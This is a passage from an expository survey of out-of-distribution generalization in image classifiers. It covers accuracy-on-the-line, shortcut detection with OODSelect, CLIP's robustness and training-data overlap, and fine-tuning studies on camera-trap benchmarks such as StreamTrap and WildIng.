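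Most of the methods meant to increase robustness gave no effective robustness on unaltered photographs. Robustness to artificial damage predicted robustness to natural changes only weakly at best, which supports the doubts about ImageNet-C. Training on more varied data helped most consistently, but only slightly. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line, and several trained on a billion Instagram pictures were 1.5 points above it, but one trained on 300 million pictures was 0.23 points below.

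Networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool them, show why relative robustness matters. On a test that scores the worst frame in a short video clip, these networks averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 networks among them averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness. They lost little accuracy between the easier test and this one because their accuracy on the easier test was already low.

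*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison beyond ImageNet, with more than 3,000 trained models and 100,000 evaluations. The table gives some of the results. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2 and CINIC-10 are other collections with the same classes.

| Training data | New test data | $R^2$ on the probit scale | Models |
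|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| iWildCam, pretrained networks | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| iWildCam, networks trained from scratch | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Older methods such as logistic regression and nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as deep networks. Training for longer, changing the settings or using between 1% and 80% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures only moved a model along the line. More data from familiar environments therefore raised accuracy in both familiar and new environments without changing the relation between the two.

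The camera-trap results have the weakest linear fit in the table, with an $R^2$ of 0.536. Miller and colleagues call this a precise linear trend, but that description is too strong when almost half of the variation between models is unexplained. Networks pretrained on ImageNet followed a separate line on iWildCam. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet's more varied viewpoints help at new cameras. On satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead, pretraining moved models along the existing line.

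Three cases broke the pattern more clearly:

- On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.
- On CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added independently to each pixel, $R^2$ was only 0.44.
- On iWildCam with a different division of the familiar pictures into training and test sets, the relation was also less regular.

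Even a perfect line doesn't show how much of the gap comes from harder pictures. Miller and colleagues tested this for CIFAR-10, whose classes also occur in ImageNet, by applying networks trained on ImageNet to the original CIFAR-10 test set and its replicas without further training. These networks had not been trained on CIFAR-10, so they should have had no advantage on the original test set. They came closer to the diagonal, where accuracy on both sets is equal, but still scored lower on the replicas. The gap therefore seems to come partly from training on CIFAR-10 and partly from harder pictures. The web-trained model CLIP, used zero-shot, was also slightly above the ordinary line.

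### Why the points might form a line

Older theory limits how far in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy can differ, using a measure of distance between the two distributions. It allows any pattern within that limit, so it gives no reason to expect a linear relationship between the two accuracies.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce one. Suppose there are two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and that $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers with mean $y\mu$ and independent normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta^\top x$. Its accuracy satisfies

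$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) = \frac{\theta^\top \mu}{\sigma \|\theta\|}$$

In the new environment, the mean becomes $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the noise becomes $\gamma\sigma$. Substituting these values gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta^\top \Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

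The first term gives a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, which is the same for every classifier. The last term differs between classifiers but is usually small, because in many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed direction. With 100,000 dimensions, $\theta^\top\Delta/\|\theta\|$ is typically about 0.003, so all the points lie very close to the line.

The model may also explain the result with random noise. It predicts a line if the noise varies across pixels in the same way as the pictures do. To test this, Miller and colleagues added noise with the same covariance as CIFAR-10, and $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

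However, the derivation assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If all of them rely on grass to recognise cows, and the new environment has no grass, $\Delta$ points along a direction that affects every classifier's output, and the last term is no longer small. Miller and colleagues note that an adversary who knew the models could choose a shift that broke the linear relationship. An ordinary change of environment, such as a move from pastures to beaches, might also break it.

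### Estimating accuracy without new labels

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when accuracy follows a line, the agreement between two models, the share of pictures they label the same way, also follows a line. According to *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025), the two lines are often the same.

Measuring how often classifiers agree doesn't require correct labels, so a biologist could run several classifiers on unlabelled pictures from new cameras, fit the line to their agreement, and use it to estimate accuracy. If the slope were 0.8 and the intercept −0.2, as in the earlier example, a classifier with 90% accuracy at familiar cameras should have about 79.5% accuracy at new ones.

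*ODP-Bench* (2025) used 29 datasets to compare ten ways of predicting out-of-distribution performance, and supplies 1,444 trained models for such tests. The methods worked on artificially damaged pictures, which earlier studies had mostly used, but did not work well on varied natural shifts, where people most need the estimates.

### From straight lines to rare shortcuts

Some researchers have drawn a larger conclusion from these lines, that harmful shortcuts are uncommon outside the laboratory. The argument runs as follows:

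1. A harmful shortcut raises accuracy in familiar environments and lowers it in new ones.
2. If such shortcuts were common, models with higher ID accuracy would tend to have lower OOD accuracy, because they would exploit the shortcuts more.
3. On most benchmarks, models with higher ID accuracy have higher OOD accuracy.
4. Harmful shortcuts are therefore uncommon.

The premise about what better models would do is doubtful, because models differ in more than their use of shortcuts. A larger network may recognise both the animal and the fence post better than a small one. If recognising the animal better helps it more than relying on the fence post hurts it, the larger network will still be more accurate at new cameras. All models could also depend on a shortcut to the same degree. They would then all lose accuracy in a new environment, but they could keep the same ranking and still fall on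 a line.

ImageNet contains at least one shortcut that the usual tests did not expose. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that models from ResNet-50 to large pretrained ones use a watermark as a cue for the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the ImageNet validation pictures lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average, and lowered ResNet-50's from 76.1% to 49.4%. Yet for networks trained on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-V2 had followed an almost perfect straight line when plotted against accuracy on ImageNet. A straight line on one new test set is therefore poor evidence that models have learned no harmful shortcuts. The result doesn't show that watermarks cause many errors in practice, because few people would watermark every picture.

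### When does a shift expose a shortcut?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) object in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most benchmarks do not test whether models rely on shortcuts. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the new data.

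An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition. The link between the non-causal features and the label must reverse in the new environment, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise.

Suppose a classifier receives two measurements of each picture, one of the animal's shape and one of the background. Each averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. A rule that uses only shape is right in $\Phi(1)$ = 84.1% of cases, and a rule that adds the two measurements is right in $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2})$ = 92.1%. If the background measurement averages $+r$ for cows and $-r$ for camels in a new place, the combined rule's accuracy becomes $\Phi((1+r)/\sqrt{2})$, which is lower than the shape-only rule's when $r$ is below $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about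 0.41.

| Strength of the background cue in the new place ($r$) | Shape only | Shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.7 | 84.1% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | 84.1% | 80.2% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The combined rule is the less accurate one only when $r$ drops below $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 0.41. When $r$ is 0.7, using the background makes the combined rule 3.6 points less accurate than it was originally, but it is still the better rule. A benchmark with this shift would have a generalization gap caused entirely by the background, and the model with higher ID accuracy would also have higher OOD accuracy. A generalization gap and OOD accuracy that rises with ID accuracy are therefore both compatible with reliance on backgrounds.

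Reversing a shortcut in the test may also fail to expose it if the training data already contain examples of the reversal. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a training environment to Colored MNIST in which colour usually indicated the wrong label, as it did in the test. Accuracy in the worst environment then came much closer to accuracy in the typical one. Adding an environment in which colour still agreed with the label did not have this effect.

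Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited leading datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. The audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, according to *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a Stanford HAI article about the work. The article names CivilComments, a collection of online comments, as a dataset where spurious correlations are a real concern. The researchers list the few datasets that meet their conditions and suggest looking for more in natural upheavals such as a pandemic.

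The audit may explain why ordinary training is so hard to beat. If using every correlation works best on a benchmark, a method that discards some of them can only reduce accuracy. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests a different reason. In Colored MNIST and Waterbirds, the misleading signal is simple and shifts strongly, which helps methods that compare environments. The shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtle and involve many features, so the conditions that let a method learn to remove spurious correlations may not hold. If so, shortcuts could reduce accuracy on these benchmarks and special methods would still not help.

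A benchmark can lack a linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new environments without being good at exposing shortcuts. Random noise on CIFAR-10 weakened the relationship even though no spurious correlation had been planted in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the relationship negative. Someone who picks benchmarks only because they lack this relationship could end up with noisy ones.

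Whether a benchmark is "misspecified" also depends on its purpose. iWildCam was built to measure how well models work at new cameras. Habitat can be a genuine clue to species, so it is reasonable for a benchmark with that purpose to reward models for using it. The same benchmark may be nearly useless for testing whether models can avoid relying on misleading cues. Stanford HAI describes a case where this matters, in which a model for detecting collapsed lungs had learned to look for the chest tube that doctors insert after the diagnosis. Such a model could miss the very patients who have not been treated yet.

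### OODSelect: looking inside the average

Accuracy in a new environment can rise with accuracy in a familiar one even when the models' shortcut fails on some of the new pictures, because the benchmark also includes pictures on which the shortcut works. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OODSelect, a method for finding the new pictures on which models that are more accurate in the familiar environment do worse. Sara Beery, who led the 2018 camera-trap experiment, co-wrote the paper.

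Suppose that model B has higher ID accuracy than model A, and that the OOD data consist of 70% ordinary pictures and 30% infrared ones:

| Pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (70%) | 60% | 75% |
| Infrared (30%) | 50% | 35% |
| All | 57% | 63% |

Overall, the model with better ID accuracy wins by 6 points. On the infrared pictures it loses by 15, which the total conceals.

In this example the groups have names. OODSelect works without them, in four steps:

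1. Train many different models on the familiar environments, and record each model's ID accuracy on the probit scale.
2. Test every model on every OOD example, and fill in a table $Z$ in which $Z_{ij}$ is 1 if model $i$ gets example $j$ right and 0 otherwise.
3. Fix a number $S$ of examples to select, and give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1.
4. Adjust the weights step by step so that the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected examples becomes as low as possible.

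The quantity to minimise is

$$\text{corr}\left(a_{\text{ID}},\, a_{\text{OOD}}(s)\right) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where $a_{\text{ID}}$ and $a_{\text{OOD}}(s)$ list the models' transformed accuracies. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$. Checking every possible subset would be impossible, but continuous weights allow the same kind of gradient-based search that trains neural networks. The search does not always succeed, because a dataset may contain no subset of the desired size with a negative correlation.

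The next table shows the largest subsets that Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count as negative (a Pearson correlation of −0.3 or lower). They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. The rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect it less than they affect the Pearson correlation.

| Dataset and new environment | Correlation, all examples | Largest negative subset | Correlation in the subset | Rank correlation in the subset |
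|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS, LabelMe pictures | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| TerraIncognita, location L46 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
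| PACS, sketches | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays have a negative subset that makes up more than half of the data. The overall correlation can still be positive if better models do slightly worse on most examples and much better on the rest. For instance, a model that is 3 points worse on 77% of the X-rays and 20 points better on the other 23% is 2.3 points better overall.

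At camera location L46, the correlation was −0.77 on a selection of 1,000 pictures. The selected pictures included half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while those left out looked more like the training data, such as bobcats in daylight in the middle of the frame. This fits the idea that models had learned cues that work best in clear daytime pictures. However, this explanation is based on looking at examples, and when the researchers had language and vision models describe the differences, their descriptions were inconsistent.

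Camelyon17 was Miller and colleagues' main exception, but its overall correlations here are high. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of models. A set of models that ranges from useless to excellent will usually produce a high Pearson correlation, even if ID accuracy doesn't predict how the good models rank in the new environment. At hospital 5, the rank correlation over all examples was only 0.48. A trend across models with 50% to 95% ID accuracy therefore gives a developer little help in choosing between one at 94% and one at 95%.

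### Could chance or bad labels produce these subsets?

Choosing test examples by how models perform on them can create an artificial pattern in the results. ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. In Taori and colleagues' plot, models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on this set, and accuracy rises steeply for models just above ResNet-50. OODSelect has tens of thousands of examples to choose from, so it might similarly pick up chance patterns in particular models' errors.

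The researchers' main protection is to use different models for choosing and testing examples. They select examples with 60% of the models, tune the procedure with another 20%, and report the correlation for the last 20%. One model's accidental error is unlikely to recur in models that played no part in the selection. In a stricter version, they keep whole families of networks on one side of this split. The conclusions stayed the same, although the strength of the correlations changed.

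Random subsets of the same size as the selected ones kept the positive correlation in nearly all cases. For the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was usually near zero, which suggests that OODSelect does more than collect difficult pictures. Exceptions include the 500 hardest examples from Camelyon17's hospital 5, where the correlation was −0.51.

Rank correlations leave the conclusions unchanged for the chest X-rays and CivilComments, but not for every dataset, contrary to what Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues write. For PACS and hospital 5, the rank correlation in the subset is positive, so a few unusual models may have caused the negative result.

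Different labelling rules could also make better models look worse. Suppose the training hospitals label a slightly enlarged heart as a finding and the new hospital does not. The models that best learned the training hospitals' rule would then be marked wrong most often on these patients, even if they used no shortcut. The chest X-ray sources have different annotation guidelines, so they do not clearly meet the condition that labels mean the same everywhere. The camera-trap data come closer, so the smaller subset at L46 is more convincing evidence of shortcuts than the much larger one in the X-rays.

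Zero-shot models provide a partial check on whether the labels in the selected subsets are simply wrong. Models with higher accuracy on the familiar data also had higher accuracy on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. If the labels were simply wrong, the better models should have scored lower on those subsets. This does not rule out different labelling rules, because the zero-shot models had not been trained on either hospital's rules. The researchers point out that it also does not show that these models resist shortcuts, since both sets may be equally new or equally familiar to them.

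### Which patients were in the X-ray subset?

The X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormality. The models trained on four public collections, and the new environment was MIMIC-CXR, which comes from a single institution. Scans without a finding made up 39% of the 55,000 selected images and 38% of the full set, so OODSelect had not just picked out one class.

The selected images differed significantly from the full set in patients' sex and race, support devices, and the label "Pleural Other", which covers less common conditions of the lining of the lungs. The reported prevalence of "Pleural Other" was 68% in the selected images and 61% in the full set. The researchers conclude that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions and on those with an enlarged cardiomediastinum, the region around the heart.

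A 7-point difference in prevalence is weak evidence for that conclusion. A condition can be somewhat more common in a subset even if models do no worse on patients who have it. A direct test would be to check whether better models score lower across all patients with pleural conditions, including those OODSelect did not pick.

### What a benchmark should report

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues recommend running OODSelect on every new benchmark, reporting scores on any large subset it finds, and developing methods that improve both the subset score and the average score. They have released their selections so that others don't have to train thousands of models again.

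Average accuracy is still useful. In the example with infrared pictures, model B makes 6 fewer errors per 100 pictures, so a biologist who corrects labels by hand should prefer it if all errors are equally serious. An average over a whole test set is also less sensitive to chance than a score on a small part of it, and nobody chose its examples to make a model look bad. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious, but reply that a link such as the one between occupation and gender can hold almost everywhere and still harm the people it does not fit.

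The published abstract of the OODSelect paper says the positive correlation "can be" an artifact of combining different kinds of examples, while an earlier version said "is often". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better. Even when the overall correlation is such an artifact, it correctly describes the average.

But an average depends on the mix of examples in the test set. Model B is 15 points better on ordinary pictures and 15 points worse on infrared ones, so its average is higher only when infrared pictures make up less than half of the total. At a camera where 80% of the pictures are infrared, model A would score 52% and model B 43%. A biologist could work this out before installing the camera if the two groups were scored separately. With only the overall scores of 57% for model A and 63% for model B, the biologist would probably choose model B, which is the worse model for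 that camera.

Named groups are therefore more useful in practice than a list of selected images. MIT IMES's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* suggests that a hospital could use the subsets on which its model does poorly. To do so, the hospital needs to know whether a new patient belongs to such a subset, and a list of old X-rays doesn't provide a rule for that. OODSelect can help researchers find groups to examine, such as night pictures or patients with a certain device. A benchmark could then report the average score, each group's score and share of the examples, and the ID score for comparison.

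## What counts as unseen for a model pretrained on web-scale data

Comparing a model's performance in familiar and new environments requires knowing which environments were in its training data. For a classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras, a list of those cameras is enough. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images, which may include sketches, blurred photographs, infrared wildlife pictures and even the test pictures themselves. Such models do far better than older ones on several of the image benchmarks. Researchers disagree about whether this is because they generalize better to unfamiliar pictures or because their training data included more pictures like those in the tests.

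### How CLIP classifies without labelled examples

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has two networks, one that turns a picture into a list of numbers and one that does the same for text. The researchers trained both on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Each training step takes a large batch of captioned pictures, raises the similarity between each picture and its own caption, and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch.

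To use CLIP zero-shot, a biologist writes a phrase for each species, such as "a photo of a coyote". The text network turns the phrase for class $c$ into a list of numbers $w_c$, the image network turns the picture into $f(x)$, and the predicted label is the class with the highest similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; w_c^\top f(x)$$

Suppose the similarity is 0.31 for "coyote" and 0.27 for "dog". CLIP multiplies similarities by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so "coyote" gets $e^{31}/(e^{31}+e^{27})$, or 98%. Users can add a species just by writing another phrase, and they can adapt the wording to the pictures. For example, the camera-trap model *CATALOG* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2024) uses phrases such as "a photo captured by a camera trap of a" followed by the species.

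Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-101, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet that has the same ImageNet accuracy.

| Test pictures | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
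| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

Because both models have the same ImageNet accuracy, the differences are also differences in effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ID accuracy predicts. No earlier training method had produced gains of this size. The last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because ImageNet-A was built from pictures that ResNet-50, a network similar to the one compared with CLIP here, had misclassified. In the other rows, CLIP gains little on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs resemble ImageNet's, and most on drawings and other renditions, which are rare in ImageNet but abundant on the web.

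### Diverse data or familiar test pictures?

CLIP differs from the ResNet in its training data, its use of language and its loss function, and any of these could explain the gains. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested these explanations separately. The researchers found the original Flickr titles and descriptions for 463,622 ImageNet pictures and trained a CLIP-style model on the pictures and text. It was no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same pictures, so learning from language could not be the main reason. The size of the training set and the loss function also explained little. Fang and colleagues concluded that the gains came from the more diverse training data.

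However, a diverse training set may include the test images. Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's training data for duplicates of test images. Across 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2%, and removing the duplicates rarely changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. That rules out memorised copies as the main explanation for CLIP's results, but a model can still benefit from having seen a very similar drawing of the same dog.

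Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this possibility in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* For each test picture, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. They then took LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, removed every picture that matched the test picture more closely, and trained CLIP on the rest. The new model's accuracy fell on some test sets but stayed high overall, so close matches cannot account for most of the gains either.

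This filter still left thousands of sketches in the training data because it removed only those too close to a test sketch. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues therefore filtered by style. They trained classifiers to separate natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings, and used them to extract about 57 million photographs and about 16 million renditions from LAION. On renditions, CLIP models trained only on photographs did much worse than models whose training data included renditions. Much of CLIP's success on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R therefore comes from training on the test style, and the paper calls the apparent generalization an illusion.

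"Illusion" fairly describes the claim that CLIP learned to recognise drawings from photographs. The word is too harsh for CLIP as a tool, because a user who wants to sort drawings does not mind that CLIP has seen drawings before. The findings are also more compatible than the dispute suggests, because diverse data can raise accuracy by making many new environments familiar. A biologist should then ask whether the web contains many pictures like those from the new camera. It may well not contain many infrared shots of a half-hidden bobcat.

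Blur and compression damage, two of the alterations in ImageNet-C, are common online, so Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built *LAION-C* with six kinds of distortion designed to be rare there, including mosaics, vertical lines and stickers that cover parts of the object. They also tested people in a laboratory, which helps show whether the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object. The distortions were hard for many models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, but the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Training on the same distortions is unlikely to explain that result. Like ImageNet-C, LAION-C tests robustness to image damage, so it gives only weak evidence about how well models handle new places and species. Its distortions will also become less unusual as copies of its pictures spread online.

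### Why fine-tuning can undo the gains

When Radford and colleagues trained a simple classifier on CLIP's features with ImageNet labels, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy on the shifted test sets fell slightly. Adjusting the whole network can reduce accuracy on shifted data more. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with training only the last layer on ten datasets. On average, full fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate in familiar environments and 7 points less accurate in new ones.

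A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a pretrained network measures two cues for "bobcat", $x_1$ by day and $x_2$ by night, and gives the score

$$v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the ideal score is $x_1 + x_2$. The new last-layer weight $v$ starts at 0.2. All the fine-tuning pictures were taken in daytime, so $x_2 = 0$ and training only needs to make $v b_1$ equal 1. If only $v$ can change, it rises to 1, and the score is also correct at night. If all the weights can change, $v$ and $b_1$ both rise. With small training steps, $b_1^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 0.96, which gives $b_1 = 1.26$ and $v = 0.79$. The day score is now correct, but $b_2$ is still 1 because $x_2$ was 0 in every training picture, so the network gives $x_2$ a weight of 0.79 at night instead of 1.

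One remedy is to train the new last layer first and the rest afterwards, when $v$ is already close to its final value. Another is WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). It averages the weights before fine-tuning, $\theta$, with the weights afterwards, $\theta'$:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta + (1-\alpha)\,\theta'$$

Averaging the weights of these two networks can work because the second started from the first, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would produce nonsense. If fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly, the network's output changes almost in proportion, so the averaged network behaves roughly as if it averaged the two models' scores. If fine-tuning weakened the night cue, averaging in the original weights restores some of it while keeping most of what the model learned about the day during fine-tuning.

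WiSE-FT beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on five shifted versions of ImageNet and raised accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. Choosing $\alpha$ poses the same problem as model selection in DomainBed, since the best value depends on an environment for which the developer has no labels.

### StreamTrap: the same camera, a month later

Jeon and colleagues built the StreamTrap benchmark to test whether a classifier fine-tuned on one camera's pictures stays accurate on later pictures from that camera. It covers 546 camera traps from 17 public datasets, each with more than 1,000 usable pictures taken over at least six months. They divided each camera's pictures into intervals of about 30 days. At each interval, a model may train on all labelled pictures so far and is then tested on the next interval. The score is accuracy averaged across species, so a rare species counts as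 much as a common one.

Without local training, BioCLIP 2 had above 90% accuracy at some of these cameras and below 80% at others. Frozen BioCLIP features varied similarly across SatoyamaCT's Japanese regions, doing well in some and badly in another. To study fine-tuning more closely, Jeon and colleagues chose 20 cameras that covered the range of zero-shot accuracy.

| Model | Average accuracy | Cameras where it was worse than zero-shot |
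|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, zero-shot | 75.8% | |
| Plain fine-tuning on all past pictures | 53.2% | 20 of 20 |
| The paper's recipe on all past pictures | 82.2% | 5 of 20 |
| The same recipe on training pictures from every interval, future ones included | 90.4% | 0 of 20 |

At one camera, plain fine-tuning cut accuracy from 66.0% to 11.4%. Change over time, such as vegetation growth and animal migration, doesn't seem to explain all such losses. Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned a model on pictures from every interval, which removes most of that change, and it still did worse than the zero-shot model at 214 of the 546 cameras.

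The other cause is that a camera only photographs the animals that happen to pass it. On average, the two most common species account for 71% of a camera's pictures (about 4,500), and the two rarest account for about 49 pictures. Plain fine-tuning lowers its average loss by favouring the common species, and a species that has not appeared yet has no training pictures to counter this. Fine-tuning therefore teaches the model to stop predicting a species that the pretrained model could recognise from its name.

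The species mix then changes from one interval to the next. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the size of the change in each species' share between consecutive intervals, then averaging the totals. If a camera goes from 80% deer and 20% foxes to 50% of each, the measure is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, out of a maximum of 2. Two of their example cameras score 0.12 and 0.77. The class mix, one of the four conditions for a clean test, is unstable even between two months at one location.

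Their recipe has two parts. One is LoRA, which leaves the pretrained weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones. The other is a loss that takes account of how many training pictures $n_c$ each species has:

$$-\log \frac{n_y \, e^{\eta_y}}{\sum_c n_c \, e^{\eta_c}}$$

Here $\eta_c$ is the model's score for species $c$, and $y$ is the correct species. During training, the counts put a species with 4,500 pictures $\ln 90$, or 4.5, ahead of one with 50, so the network doesn't need to raise its own score for the common species to reflect its frequency. In use, the counts are dropped and predictions depend only on the network's scores. On the 20 cameras, with training pictures from all intervals, either part alone added less than one point, but using both gave a substantial gain.

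The five exceptions contradict the paper's claim that the recipe "consistently outperforms" zero-shot use. The gain was also uneven. Average accuracy stayed at 85.9% at the ten cameras where zero-shot accuracy was highest, and rose from 65.8% to 78.5% at the other ten. A biologist would therefore want to know in advance how accurate the zero-shot model is at their camera, but the model's average confidence, the obvious way to estimate this, was only moderately related to its accuracy.

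Jeon and colleagues also tried WiSE-FT and two other corrections on top of the recipe. At least one of the three made up the shortfall at every examined camera where the recipe had done worse than zero-shot use. However, they picked the best settings with knowledge of the future test pictures, which a user would not have, so these results are a best case.

### Does time matter more than place?

Jeon and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on the wrong shift, because ecologists care less about how a model ranks across unfamiliar sites than about whether it stays accurate at the site they monitor. The gap between 82.2% and 90.4% supports part of this argument, because it remains after fine-tuning on the right camera. They also tested eight cameras with more than a year of pictures, and stopped updating the model after a quarter, half or three quarters of the intervals. Accuracy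 on the remaining intervals was 73.1%, 77.8% and 82.7%, compared with 76.2% for a model never fine-tuned. These scores cover different intervals, so the comparison is rough, but a few months of local pictures were evidently not enough to keep the model accurate.

One argument for still testing models at new sites is that every monitored site was once new. StreamTrap's best results require somebody to label training pictures from each interval at each camera, and a classifier that needs this saves much less labour than one that works from the first day. A biologist also needs to know whether a model works at a new camera before asking whether it still works there later. The paper's strongest evidence that recognition at new sites is still a problem is the spread in zero-shot accuracy across 546 cameras.

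### Trained in Africa, tested in America

*WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) trained models on Snapshot Serengeti, a Tanzanian collection with 46 classes, and tested them on the 2018 camera-trap pictures from the American Southwest. It used both the cis- and trans-location test pictures, all of which come from locations new to these models. The table also includes a model trained on the American data in the usual way. WildCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on camera-trap pictures, and Long-CLIP is a version that accepts longer texts.

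| Model | Camera-trap training data | 2018 cis test | 2018 trans test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | None specific to the task | 39.1% | 34.7% |
| Long-CLIP, zero-shot | None specific to the task | 42.4% | 37.6% |
| CLIP with a small trained adapter | Serengeti | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| WildCLIP | Serengeti | 41.6% | 37.5% |
| WildIng | Serengeti | 50.1% | 40.0% |
| WildCLIP | The ten American cis-locations | 91.7% | 84.5% |

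The adapter scored 84.8% on new Serengeti pictures and almost 69 points lower on the American trans test. Santamaria and colleagues attribute the fall partly to backgrounds, lighting and other conditions. But the species also changed, from wildebeest and zebras to bobcats and opossums, and training on zebras doesn't teach a model what an opossum looks like. The comparison with zero-shot CLIP is more informative because the test pictures are the same. Training on African animals made CLIP worse at naming American ones, by 12 points on one test set and 18 on the other.

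WildIng is designed to avoid this loss. ChatGPT writes several descriptions of each species, and WildIng averages their text features. Another model, LLaVA, describes the animal in each picture. WildIng compares the species descriptions with both the picture and LLaVA's description, then averages the two similarities. The idea is that a written description of a coyote's ears and tail should stay the same from one desert to another.

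WildIng builds on Long-CLIP and outperforms the untrained version by 2.4 points on the trans test and 7.7 points on the cis test. On the trans test, scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Both gains depend heavily on which language model writes the descriptions. When Llama, Qwen or Phi replaced ChatGPT, accuracy on the cis test fell to between 28.8% and 29.7%, well below plain CLIP.

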